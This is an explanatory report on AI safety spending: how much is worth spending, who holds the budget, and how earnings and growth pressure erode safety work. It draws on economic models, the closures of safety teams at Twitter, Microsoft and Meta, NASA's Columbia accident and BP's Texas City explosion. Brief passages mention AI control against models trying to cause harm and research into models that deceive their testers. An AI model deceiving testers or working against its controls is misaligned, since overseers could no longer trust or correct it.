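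Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction that arises once, after ten years. The risk falls exponentially as spending rises, as in the company example, but spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that avoidable part. Jones counts only the lives of people alive today.

The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result changes considerably with the assumptions.

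| Change to Jones's main case | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arises after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other main assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. The second reason is also why the company in the earlier example would stop spending if its safety measures were a quarter as effective.

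Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even with a low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, while Jones allows for safety spending that only partly works. Both results also depend on the very high value people place on staying alive, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

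It is less clear whether anyone could usefully spend so much. Lashkari estimates in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that all AI investment is about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's main case would have the country spend roughly 16 times as much on AI safety as on AI. By Lashkari's figures, the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP to address climate change, whose dangers are more predictable.

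Lashkari also doubts that a society can choose its safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most safety proposals affect both. If the most effective measure is to delay a model, for instance, much of the cost is lost output, which wouldn't appear in any research budget. He also questions the probabilities, which come largely from surveys of AI researchers and may reflect how the questions were worded.

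Jones's figures apply to countries, not companies. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than eight times Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026. The useful comparison is with the $69 million and $184 million in the company example, where a developer pays for its own safety work but gets only a small part of the benefit. Jones concludes that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without government intervention, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

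### Is there a single safety budget?

The calculations so far assume that whoever spends the money chooses the measures that reduce risk the most. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when that assumption holds. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, defines a safety budget as the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. This could be money or a 20% slowdown in all of the developer's work.

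There are then two ways to reduce risk. Researchers can invent better safety measures, so that the same sacrifice produces more safety, or someone can persuade the developer to sacrifice more. In the company example, better measures would make each dollar more effective, and persuasion would raise S.

This works well for what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that takes the risks seriously but believes it can't risk falling behind a less careful rival. Such a company will look for the most safety per unit of lost progress. Making it more capable could raise its safety budget, because a developer with a comfortable lead gives up less by slowing down. Redwood Research expects that effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

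A single budget can also make sense when a developer cares less about safety than its staff do. If valuable employees threaten to leave, managers might agree to give up a certain amount of progress and let those employees choose the safety measures. The employees would pick the ones they think reduce risk the most, and could check from the inside whether the company kept its word.

The idea that safety spending is an investment fails when a company is trying to satisfy people who judge safety differently or can't judge it well. A developer facing criticism from poorly informed staff will choose whatever calms them at the lowest cost. If it needs a good report from outside assessors, it will work on the problems those assessors can explain to their audience. A law may require a particular test long after researchers have found a better one. In each case the company gives up some usefulness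 but may reduce risk only slightly.

Suppose the company in the example spends $69 million on safety, but half goes to measures that only impress outsiders. Only about $35 million reduces risk, so the probability of an accident is 5% instead of 2.5%. With the same split, the company would have to double its budget to $139 million to get back to 2.5%. Its accounts would then show twice the safety spending of an equally safe company that spent its whole safety budget on reducing risk.

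Redwood Research expects both situations to arise as AI becomes more dangerous. Where outside pressure drives the spending, Redwood suggests either pushing for particular measures or trying to direct a company's general willingness to act towards measures that help. It also favours techniques that work even when the company using them isn't very committed. One example is AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Outsiders can test AI control more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

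## Does it matter who controls the safety budget?

Control of the safety budget matters because whoever pays for a safety test must give up something else, and a product manager gives up different things from a lawyer or a chief executive. It also affects how much safety staff know about the product and whether anyone has to listen to them. The evidence comes from interviews with staff at technology companies, three team closures and, in the most detail, NASA, which for decades paid its safety offices out of the budgets of the programmes they checked.

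### Four ways to hold the money

Some companies that use AI make a new chief AI officer or an existing executive responsible for it, while others leave it to business units or a committee, according to the British standards body BSI (2026). They can assign control of the safety budget in similar ways. The table shows what each arrangement tends to lead to, though companies can combine several.

| Who holds the money | Who gains from a cut | Who can block the cut | What safety staff know about the product |
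|---|---|---|---|
| Product teams | The product manager, who can fund features and may launch sooner | Usually nobody outside the product's own management | A lot, because they work beside the engineers |
| A central safety team | The finance chief and whichever team gets the money instead | The executive in charge of the safety team | Less, and they often learn it late |
| A security, legal or compliance chief | That chief's other work, such as privacy | That chief, with the law's support if a rule requires the work | They know the rules well but often not the model |
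| The chief executive or board, as a reserve | Whatever else the company wants to fund | The chief executive, or directors if they have the power | Only what staff bring to them |

A product manager who pays for safety work from her own budget has the clearest reason to cut it. Suppose a test costs $2 million and delays a launch by three weeks, and each week of delay loses $1 million in sales. Skipping the test leaves her $5 million better off. If a central team pays for the test, skipping it still leaves her $3 million better off. Moving the budget to a central team therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest. A release gate can remove the rest by blocking the launch until the test is done.

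A drawback of central funding is that product teams don't pay for tests, so they may ask for more than the safety team can do, or hand over work that only their own engineers understand well enough to do.

A central team is also easy to close. If a company had 40 safety staff in one team, an executive could dismiss them all in a single meeting, though everyone would notice. If the same 40 people were spread across 20 products, two to each, and every product manager failed to replace one who left, the company would lose half its safety staff without announcing a cut.

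A legal or compliance chief has a strong argument for funding any work that a law requires. But research into how future models might deceive their testers has no legal deadline, so it may lose funding to privacy work that has one.

A reserve is useful for unplanned costs, such as an extra month of testing after a model does badly. But staff have to ask for the money each time and may be refused, as OpenAI's Superalignment team usually was when it asked for spare compute.

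### Who holds it in practice

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) regularly surveys AI governance, meaning the rules, reviews and staff that control how an organisation uses AI. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), produced with the governance software company Credo AI, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that used AI. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that 49% of participants in the same survey said their organisation didn't understand its obligations well enough.

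A company can have a programme without the money to run it. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 48% of companies said they lacked the budget and resources for governance staff. It adds that people who already handle privacy, security and data governance are taking on much of the work. This is closest to the third arrangement in the table.

The IAPP's research may overstate the role of privacy staff, because many of the people it surveys work in privacy. Its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), for example, drew on more than 600 of the association's own members, in 45 countries and territories. A survey of software engineers might well find that product teams were in charge.

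Someone can also be responsible for an AI system without controlling the money. A privacy chief, for example, may answer for a system but need the product team to pay for testing it. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) finds that most companies can name an owner for AI decisions, but that the owner's role is narrow and few companies know what happens when a risk becomes an incident. Schellman sells audits, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. None of these surveys tests whether safety budgets last longer under one owner than another.

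### What the staff say

Three interview studies give a better idea of what it is like to do this work without a budget. They cover staff in "responsible AI" or ethics roles, who deal mainly with problems such as bias rather than the catastrophic risks that concern frontier developers.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had ethics in their job description or had made it a personal mission. All worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The interviewees struggled to say where in their companies ethics belonged. It seemed close to legal, research, policy, content moderation and product design, and it wasn't clear which executive the person in charge of it should report to.

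Many of them said that pressure from investors, and from boards made up mainly of investors, often undermined colleagues who wanted to put ethics first. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A senior research leader said that colleagues won't do a review they see as a roadblock that adds nothing, because they don't have to. Another said that as companies mature, responsibility moves from engineering managers to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who worry about liability. This helps explain why safety budgets might end up with a legal chief.

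Some of the work had no budget. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) spoke to 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official job, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release. Volunteers are in a weaker position than any in the table, because a manager can end their work just by giving them more to do.

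The same study found that staff placed in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of standard product measures, such as clicks, new users or how many customers leave, even though these might have nothing to do with the work. Others found that their performance reviews ignored responsible-AI work. This can weaken safety work even if the product manager doesn't oppose it, because a safety researcher who wants a promotion will learn to spend her time on what her manager measures.

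*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on budgets. It draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff outside ethics work. One interviewee said ethics staff needed money to collect new data when the old data had flaws, relabel existing data, and pay people to test a model for fairness. When nobody had set money aside, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay from their project budgets.

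That made diplomacy a large part of the job. One interviewee, Kate (the names are pseudonyms), rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Good relationships mattered, but reorganisations kept breaking them. One intern had three bosses in three months. He also had to look for evidence that leaving harmful content alone would lose the company more money than slowing its spread, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

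Siva, a director who worked on the product side rather than on ethics, had never consulted his company's fairness team and thought small teams couldn't audit every product. He said that each product team had its own standards and that problems rarely surfaced. But academics had criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He had a point about small teams, but his own team's checks may have missed problems that outsiders could see.

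All three studies rely on people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly through other interviewees' recommendations. The studies therefore can't show how common these problems are. They also don't compare spending under different budget owners. But they describe similar situations at different companies and in different years, where staff with no money or authority of their own depend on the goodwill of the people whose work they are meant to check.

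People at a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented early findings said that more money would not be enough. Several groups suggested that people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors and board members, should be able to stop an AI system with a veto that nothing could override.

### Three teams that companies closed

Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, went on to lead a central ethics team at Twitter that studied the company's own algorithms. In 2021 the team found that the tool Twitter used to crop photos slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter largely stopped using it as a result.

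Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and about a week later dismissed roughly half the staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. As the owner, he controlled every budget, so no executive could have protected the team. It was not obvious who would continue its work.

Twitter, now called X, became part of Musk's AI company xAI in 2025. That July, xAI apologised after its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on X. Chowdhury's team had studied different products, so the episode isn't evidence of what the team would have prevented.

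Microsoft's case was more about time than money. Its ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members at its largest, according to the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who reported its closure in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023. A reorganisation in October 2022 had left about seven. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressure would remain the same.

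Montgomery said the work was moving into product teams, and most of the staff moved elsewhere in the company. Microsoft closed what was left of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, a separate central office that writes the company's rules. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that their job had been to turn those rules into product designs.

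Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, some of them part time. That year Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures and that his managers had not withdrawn it. The ethics and society team had written a memo about an earlier version of the tool, but was mainly worried about harm to artists. Microsoft may have had more people working on responsible AI than before, but Jones's complaint suggests that some of them, or their colleagues, still couldn't stop a product.

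Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as the news outlet The Information first reported. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products, and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

Two reports from 2025 give some idea of how Meta later made such decisions. In May, NPR described internal plans to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. In August, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it, so giving lawyers and an ethicist a say was not enough to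 prevent this. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages.

Twitter acted because it was losing money, Microsoft acted to move faster, and Meta described its change as a better way to organise the work. There is no sign that anyone outside management had to approve any of the three decisions.

### The case for moving staff into product teams

Microsoft and Meta both argued that safety work improves when the people who do it work on the same teams as the people who build the product. Interviews by Ali and colleagues partly support this. Ethics staff said that reviews went well when a team was still deciding what to build, but that product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive and the launch was close. Some product teams also tried to hand the whole problem to ethics staff, even though the product teams had the expertise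 on the model. A safety researcher inside the product team would find it easier to avoid both problems.

A central team can also be easy to ignore, as Siva's answers show. With a fairness specialist on his own staff, he would at least have had to talk to her.

But the companies' argument is about where safety staff work, while the problems that Rakova and colleagues describe come from who evaluates and pays them. A company could place safety staff in product teams and still have a central safety chief pay their salaries, evaluate their work and decide on their promotion. A product manager could still ignore their advice but couldn't fire them.

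Whether a move like Microsoft's or Meta's strengthens safety depends on how many of the transferred staff still work on safety a year later, who decides their pay, and whether they can delay a launch. The companies mostly haven't published these details, so an outsider can't tell whether the safety team has been better organised or is gradually being cut.

### NASA and the space shuttle

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit one of its wings during launch. Investigators had access to NASA's budgets, staff and internal records, so the case shows who paid for safety more fully than anything available on an AI company. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

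NASA had tried several times to make its safety staff independent, but had never changed who paid them. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight programme funded the agency's reliability office, which no longer appeared on the organisation charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended on other programmes and centres for funding.

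In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not adopted when it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

Meanwhile the shuttle's own budget was shrinking. The White House requested $4.1 billion for the shuttle for 1993 and $3.2 billion for 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). The programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. The shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of that time, dismissed the idea that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap".

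The shuttle lost so much partly because the White House budget office ruled in 1994 that NASA must cover any overspending on the International Space Station from its money for human spaceflight. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that category, so its budget became the station's reserve. Between 1997 and 2000, about $300 million moved from the shuttle to the station. A safety team that shares a fixed research budget with a company's next big model could lose money in the same way if the model goes over budget.

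The cuts were to the whole shuttle programme, not to a separate safety budget, and NASA didn't cut all safety work equally. But it postponed upgrades meant to make the shuttle safer and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. It also handed much of the work to a contractor and lost engineers who knew the vehicle well. As a result, its safety staff had less knowledge as well as less independence.

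The board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes, one that keeps submarines from flooding and one that runs nuclear reactors on ships. Both keep technical decisions and funding for safety away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The reactor programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It makes the engineers who set the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate office of inspectors, so those engineers have both the knowledge and the authority to refuse an exception.

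The Navy programmes differ from NASA in training and discipline as well as funding, and a submarine's reactor is a more mature technology than the shuttle was. Nobody can tell how much of the Navy programmes' record comes from who controls the money.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide on any exceptions to technical requirements. Spaceflight Now reported that the board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over all shuttle safety work. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

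The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) predicts that vigilance will fade as memories of the accident do, and that NASA will resist some of the changes. The Board therefore required a detailed plan for the new bodies before NASA could fly again, and asked NASA to report its progress to Congress every year during the budget review.

Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's head, promised to comply fully with the recommendations, according to PBS (2003). SpaceNews reported that NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to examine programmes across the agency, and that an outside group led by two former astronauts assessed its preparations for returning to flight. Over the next few years, NASA gave its chief engineer and safety chief formal technical authority, and it came to require that people with this authority be funded from outside the projects they check.

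The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, all without losing a crew. That is weak evidence for the new arrangement, because the shuttle had also flown 87 missions without losing a crew under the old one, between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia.

A launch decision in 2006 is a better test. Foam was still coming off the shuttle's fuel tank, and both the chief engineer and the safety chief formally recommended against flying, which they could do without risking their funding. Michael Griffin, who by then ran NASA, had the final say. He heard their objections and decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted his decision, and the shuttle returned safely.

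## Do quarterly earnings targets lead companies to cut safety?

Quarterly earnings targets probably do lead some companies to neglect safety. The most direct evidence is that, among listed US companies, workplace injuries are somewhat more common at those that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. But studies of nuclear plants and of companies bought by private investors found that a stronger interest in profit could leave safety unharmed or even improve it. Nobody seems to have studied this effect at frontier AI developers, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026.

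An earnings target is the quarterly profit that analysts forecast or management has promised. Missing one even slightly can be costly. eBay's shares fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A product manager, a safety chief and a chief executive can all feel pressure to meet the target, so moving the safety budget from one to another doesn't remove that pressure.

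### How the pressure works when nobody is fooled

Economists disagree about whether this pressure does harm. The finance scholar Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that investors can work out what a company is worth, so managers who sacrifice valuable work to raise quarterly earnings only lower the share price. On that view, short-sighted managers must own too little stock or misunderstand what determines its price. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers who care about the share price are short-sighted even though investors are perfectly rational.

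In the model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which depends on how good the business is, and a temporary part, such as luck. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good year as partly luck and partly a sign of good years to come. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping work that would have raised later profits, which Stein treats as borrowing from next year's profit at a high interest rate. Investors can't see how much managers borrow, but they can estimate it.

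Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if its managers never skipped worthwhile work to raise current profit. Instead, they skip some every year, which adds $10 million to that year's profit but cuts the next year's by $14 million. The company therefore reports $96 million a year, $4 million less than it could earn. Investors expect the managers to do this, so they correctly infer that the business could earn $100 million, but they price the shares on the $96 million it will actually make.

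The managers can't easily stop. If they skipped nothing for one year, they would still lose $14 million because of the year before, and profit would be $86 million. Investors would assume that this included the usual $10 million boost and conclude that the underlying business had earned only $90 million. If they treated 40% of that $10 million shortfall as lasting, they would lower their forecasts by $4 million for every future year. At a discount rate of 10%, that would reduce the company's market value by $40 million.

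Stein's equation gives the point at which managers stop borrowing. An extra dollar of profit now is worth a dollar to shareholders, but it also raises investors' forecasts and so the share price. Managers gain from the higher price on the shares they are about to sell, while the later cost falls only on the shares they keep. They go on borrowing until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here c′(b) is next year's profit given up for the last dollar gained now, and r is the discount rate, which is 10% in the table. π is the fraction of their shares that managers are about to sell, and α is the fraction of a change in profit that investors treat as lasting.

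| Fraction of shares managers will sell (π) | Fraction of a profit change treated as lasting (α) | Next year's profit given up for the last $1 gained now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $1.10 |
| 10% | 10% | $1.34 |
| 10% | 40% | $1.71 |
| 20% | 40% | $2.48 |

When π is zero, managers reject only projects that return less than 10%, as shareholders would want. The example company's situation is close to the third row, where managers reject any hidden project that returns less than 71% in a year.

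Managers cut the spending that investors can't easily see. A new factory appears in the accounts, so if managers cancel one, investors can see that profit rose because investment fell. Stein's examples of hidden investment are extra attention to customers and temporarily low prices, and much safety spending is hidden in the same way. If a developer ends a $50 million safety programme, its accounts may look the same as if it had stopped wasting $50 million on idle chips.

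Stein's model also explains why the pressure varies. π can reflect more than literal share sales. It is higher for a company that will soon need to raise money or might be taken over, and lower for one with plenty of cash. α is low for a start-up whose future depends on a product it hasn't developed yet, because this year's profit is a poor guide to later years.

Stein offers the chip maker Analog Devices as a suggestive example. By the end of 1984, it had put more than $28 million into young technology companies, and accounting rules let it leave their continuing losses out of its own profit. The rules changed in 1985, and over the next three years the costs of these ventures averaged 18% of profit. Analog's new investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million. But Analog's spending on its own research also reduced profit and kept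 growing quickly, so the accounting change can't fully explain the drop.

Company accounts are a poor source of better evidence because they don't show the spending that managers are most likely to cut. Researchers have instead asked executives what they would do and looked for the consequences in injury records.

### What executives say they would cut

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 US financial executives and in-depth interviews with others. The survey asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would reduce discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

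In the same survey, 78% of executives said they would give up some long-term value to smooth profits from one period to the next. Executives preferred cutting real spending to making legal accounting adjustments that would have produced the same profit without stopping any work. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when auditors and regulators were examining accounting adjustments more closely than cancelled projects.

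The answers are fairly believable because executives had little reason to invent such an unflattering habit. But only about a tenth of those contacted responded, and they described what they might do rather than what they had done. The survey also didn't ask about safety. The closest item was maintenance, and an executive who would postpone repainting an office might never postpone repairing a pressure valve.

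### What the injury records show

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for actual harm by matching analysts' earnings forecasts with injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual shops and factories between 2002 and 2011. Their sample had 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies and excluded banks and regulated industries.

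Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met or just beat the earnings forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. A company that barely makes the forecast is more likely to have strained to get there. OHS Insider reported that about one in 24 workers was injured at the companies that just made it, against one in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat the forecast.

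The extra injuries were associated with both heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. A company can therefore become less safe without cutting its safety budget if it gives the same employees more work. An AI developer that released twice as many models with the same number of testers would have this problem even if its safety spending stayed constant.

Caskey and Ozel also found a weaker link at companies with more union members, with insurance premiums that rose more steeply after injuries, or with more government business. Unions, insurers and government customers can each make injuries expensive for the company. This fits the idea that managers cut safety when the consequences come later or fall on others.

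The study doesn't prove that the targets caused the injuries. A late rush of orders could lift a company just past its forecast and also tire its workers. That probably isn't the full explanation, because companies that beat forecasts comfortably should often have been busy too, yet they had fewer injuries. The injury records are also yearly, so they can't show whether safety got worse in the last weeks of a particular quarter.

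Analysts can also make companies safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. The link was stronger in industries with weaker unions and, according to the published version, at companies with weak internal governance. Companies with more analysts also invested more in safety. Their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls, and their chief executives' contracts were more likely to include safety clauses.

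This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result because analysts both set forecasts that managers try to reach and ask questions about the business. Questions about injuries make some of the hidden spending visible, which in Stein's model weakens the reason to cut it. But analysts could ask about injuries because companies had to count them, and frontier developers publish no comparable figure.

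A company may also cut safety because it is short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that injury rates rose with debt and after drops in cash flow, and fell after companies received extra cash. To check whether money was the cause, they used events that changed a company's finances for reasons unrelated to its safety, including a temporary US tax break on foreign profits that companies brought home.

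They also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less, so neglecting safety apparently didn't serve shareholders. The remedy depends on whether the cause is a lack of money or an earnings target. A loan would help a factory that can't afford new machine guards, but it would do little for one whose managers have the money and prefer to report it as profit.

### Texas City

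Frequent injuries are easier to study than disasters, but they can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened into the air. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, published its findings in 2007.

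The board concluded that BP's senior executives had damaged safety at the refinery by cutting costs, failing to invest and pressing for production. BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs at its refineries after it merged with Amoco, the site's previous owner, at the end of 1998. It asked for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the Texas City plant was in poor repair. The refinery's central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and its budget had halved. A single control-room operator was running three units when the tower overflowed.

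The refinery's injury rate had been the lowest in its history the year before, and managers took this as a sign that the plant was safe. But the rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, and preventing explosions takes different equipment and training. Caskey and Ozel's measure would have shown the refinery getting safer in 2004. An AI developer could make the same mistake by taking a low rate of rude or wrong chatbot answers as evidence that its agents won't break into another company's systems.

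Texas City is strong evidence that budget cuts can contribute to a disaster, but weak evidence about quarterly targets, because BP made the cuts to meet cost goals it had set for its own refineries, not to beat a particular forecast. The cuts began about six years before the explosion, so a study comparing each year's accidents with that year's profits would have missed the connection. By 2005, some of the managers who made the first cuts had moved to other jobs.

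### When stronger profit motives didn't harm safety

The US nuclear industry is a good test of the opposite view. In the late 1990s and 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities could usually recover their costs through customers' bills, but the new owners sold power at market prices and kept whatever they saved, so some policymakers feared they would spend less on safety.

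In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared nuclear reactors before and after they were sold, with reactors that kept the same owners as a control group. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and the regulator's enforcement actions. Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

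A likely reason is that safety and profit depend on much of the same work at a nuclear plant. A badly maintained reactor shuts down more often, and its owner loses sales every hour it is off. The regulator also stayed in place after each sale, with inspectors at the plants and the power to close them. Hausman's measures can't rule out a small rise in the chance of a meltdown, since meltdowns are too rare to measure their rate directly.

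Some AI safety work fits this pattern, because customers won't buy an agent that might delete their files. But a model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen may still work perfectly for paying customers. Removing that ability, or studying how a later model might deceive its testers, doesn't keep the product running the way maintenance keeps a reactor running.

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that after private equity firms bought listed US companies, injury rates at those companies' workplaces fell by 11% to 15% and stayed lower. Injury rates did not fall similarly at companies that were already private before the buyout. The fall at listed companies is the opposite of what Cohn and Wardlaw's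 findings about debt might suggest.

This is evidence that owners who want high returns don't always neglect safety. It also supports the case against quarterly targets, because safety improved only at companies that had left the stock market. Cohn and colleagues think the likely explanation is reduced pressure for short-term results. An owner who plans to sell in five years can pay for training this year and still benefit from it.

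However, buyers don't choose companies at random and may prefer ones with obvious problems to fix. Five years is also long enough for an owner to profit from safer warehouses, but perhaps not from research on dangers that may appear in later AI models. A private owner with a short horizon could neglect that research as easily as a listed company does.

### Research after a stock-market listing

For an AI developer, effects on research matter at least as much as effects on injuries. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) looks at about 1,800 companies that applied to list in the United States between 1985 and 2003, and compares those that completed the listing with those that withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would be misleading, because companies often list just after a success.

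If the Nasdaq stock index fell in the two months after a company applied to list its shares, the company was more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies that listed and those that withdrew.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but later patents cited theirs about 40% less often, which suggests that the research was less original. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms' technology, so they were partly changing how they got new ideas.

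A listed developer could likewise keep its safety budget and head count but lose its most original researchers, because people can afford to leave once their shares become valuable and easy to sell. The study is only indirect evidence, since most of the companies were far smaller than today's frontier developers and patents don't measure safety. Bernstein found a smaller decline at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. These executives are harder to remove, so they can probably worry less about a bad quarter.

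### What carries over to AI

In Stein's model, managers can cut what investors don't see, and this problem applies to AI at least as well as to factories. The size of the effect in the injury studies doesn't carry over to AI, partly because serious AI accidents are too rare to count in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers had a 5% chance of a serious incident in any quarter. Together they would have about one a year. If earnings pressure raised that chance by an eighth, which is close to the gap between one injury in 24 workers and one in 27, there would be one extra incident every eight years. Researchers could not distinguish that increase from chance, especially while the models kept changing. They would have to look at warning signs instead, such as shorter testing periods or fewer staff per model.

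Research is also a much larger share of costs in AI. At Anthropic, research compute alone accounted for an estimated 42% of costs in 2025. Managers therefore have plenty to cut before safety, such as a training run that isn't going well. But investors value a developer largely for its future models, so they might react badly to a fall in total research spending. Moving chips from safety experiments to the next model would leave the total unchanged, so investors wouldn't notice.

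The biggest difference is what investors want. Aghion and Stein (2008) analyse companies that must divide their effort between growing sales and raising profit margins. Managers who care about the share price favour whichever one investors are watching, and investors watch whichever one they think the company is pursuing. These choices reinforce each other until something makes both sides switch.

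Investors in AI are mostly watching growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% during its third quarter of 2026, on preliminary figures, and Mowshowitz still called that "not good growth". Investors cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). After the shares began trading, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the past year. A fund manager quoted in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) said that such a price "assumes years of rapid growth".

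Under a growth target, a manager has less reason to cancel safety work to save money, since investors will accept the expense. The manager may instead be tempted to release a model before testing is finished, or to use a safety team's chips to serve customers. Neither would necessarily reduce the safety budget in the company's accounts. A growth target can therefore harm safety as much as an earnings target can, and the harm wouldn't show up in the studies of companies that narrowly beat profit forecasts.

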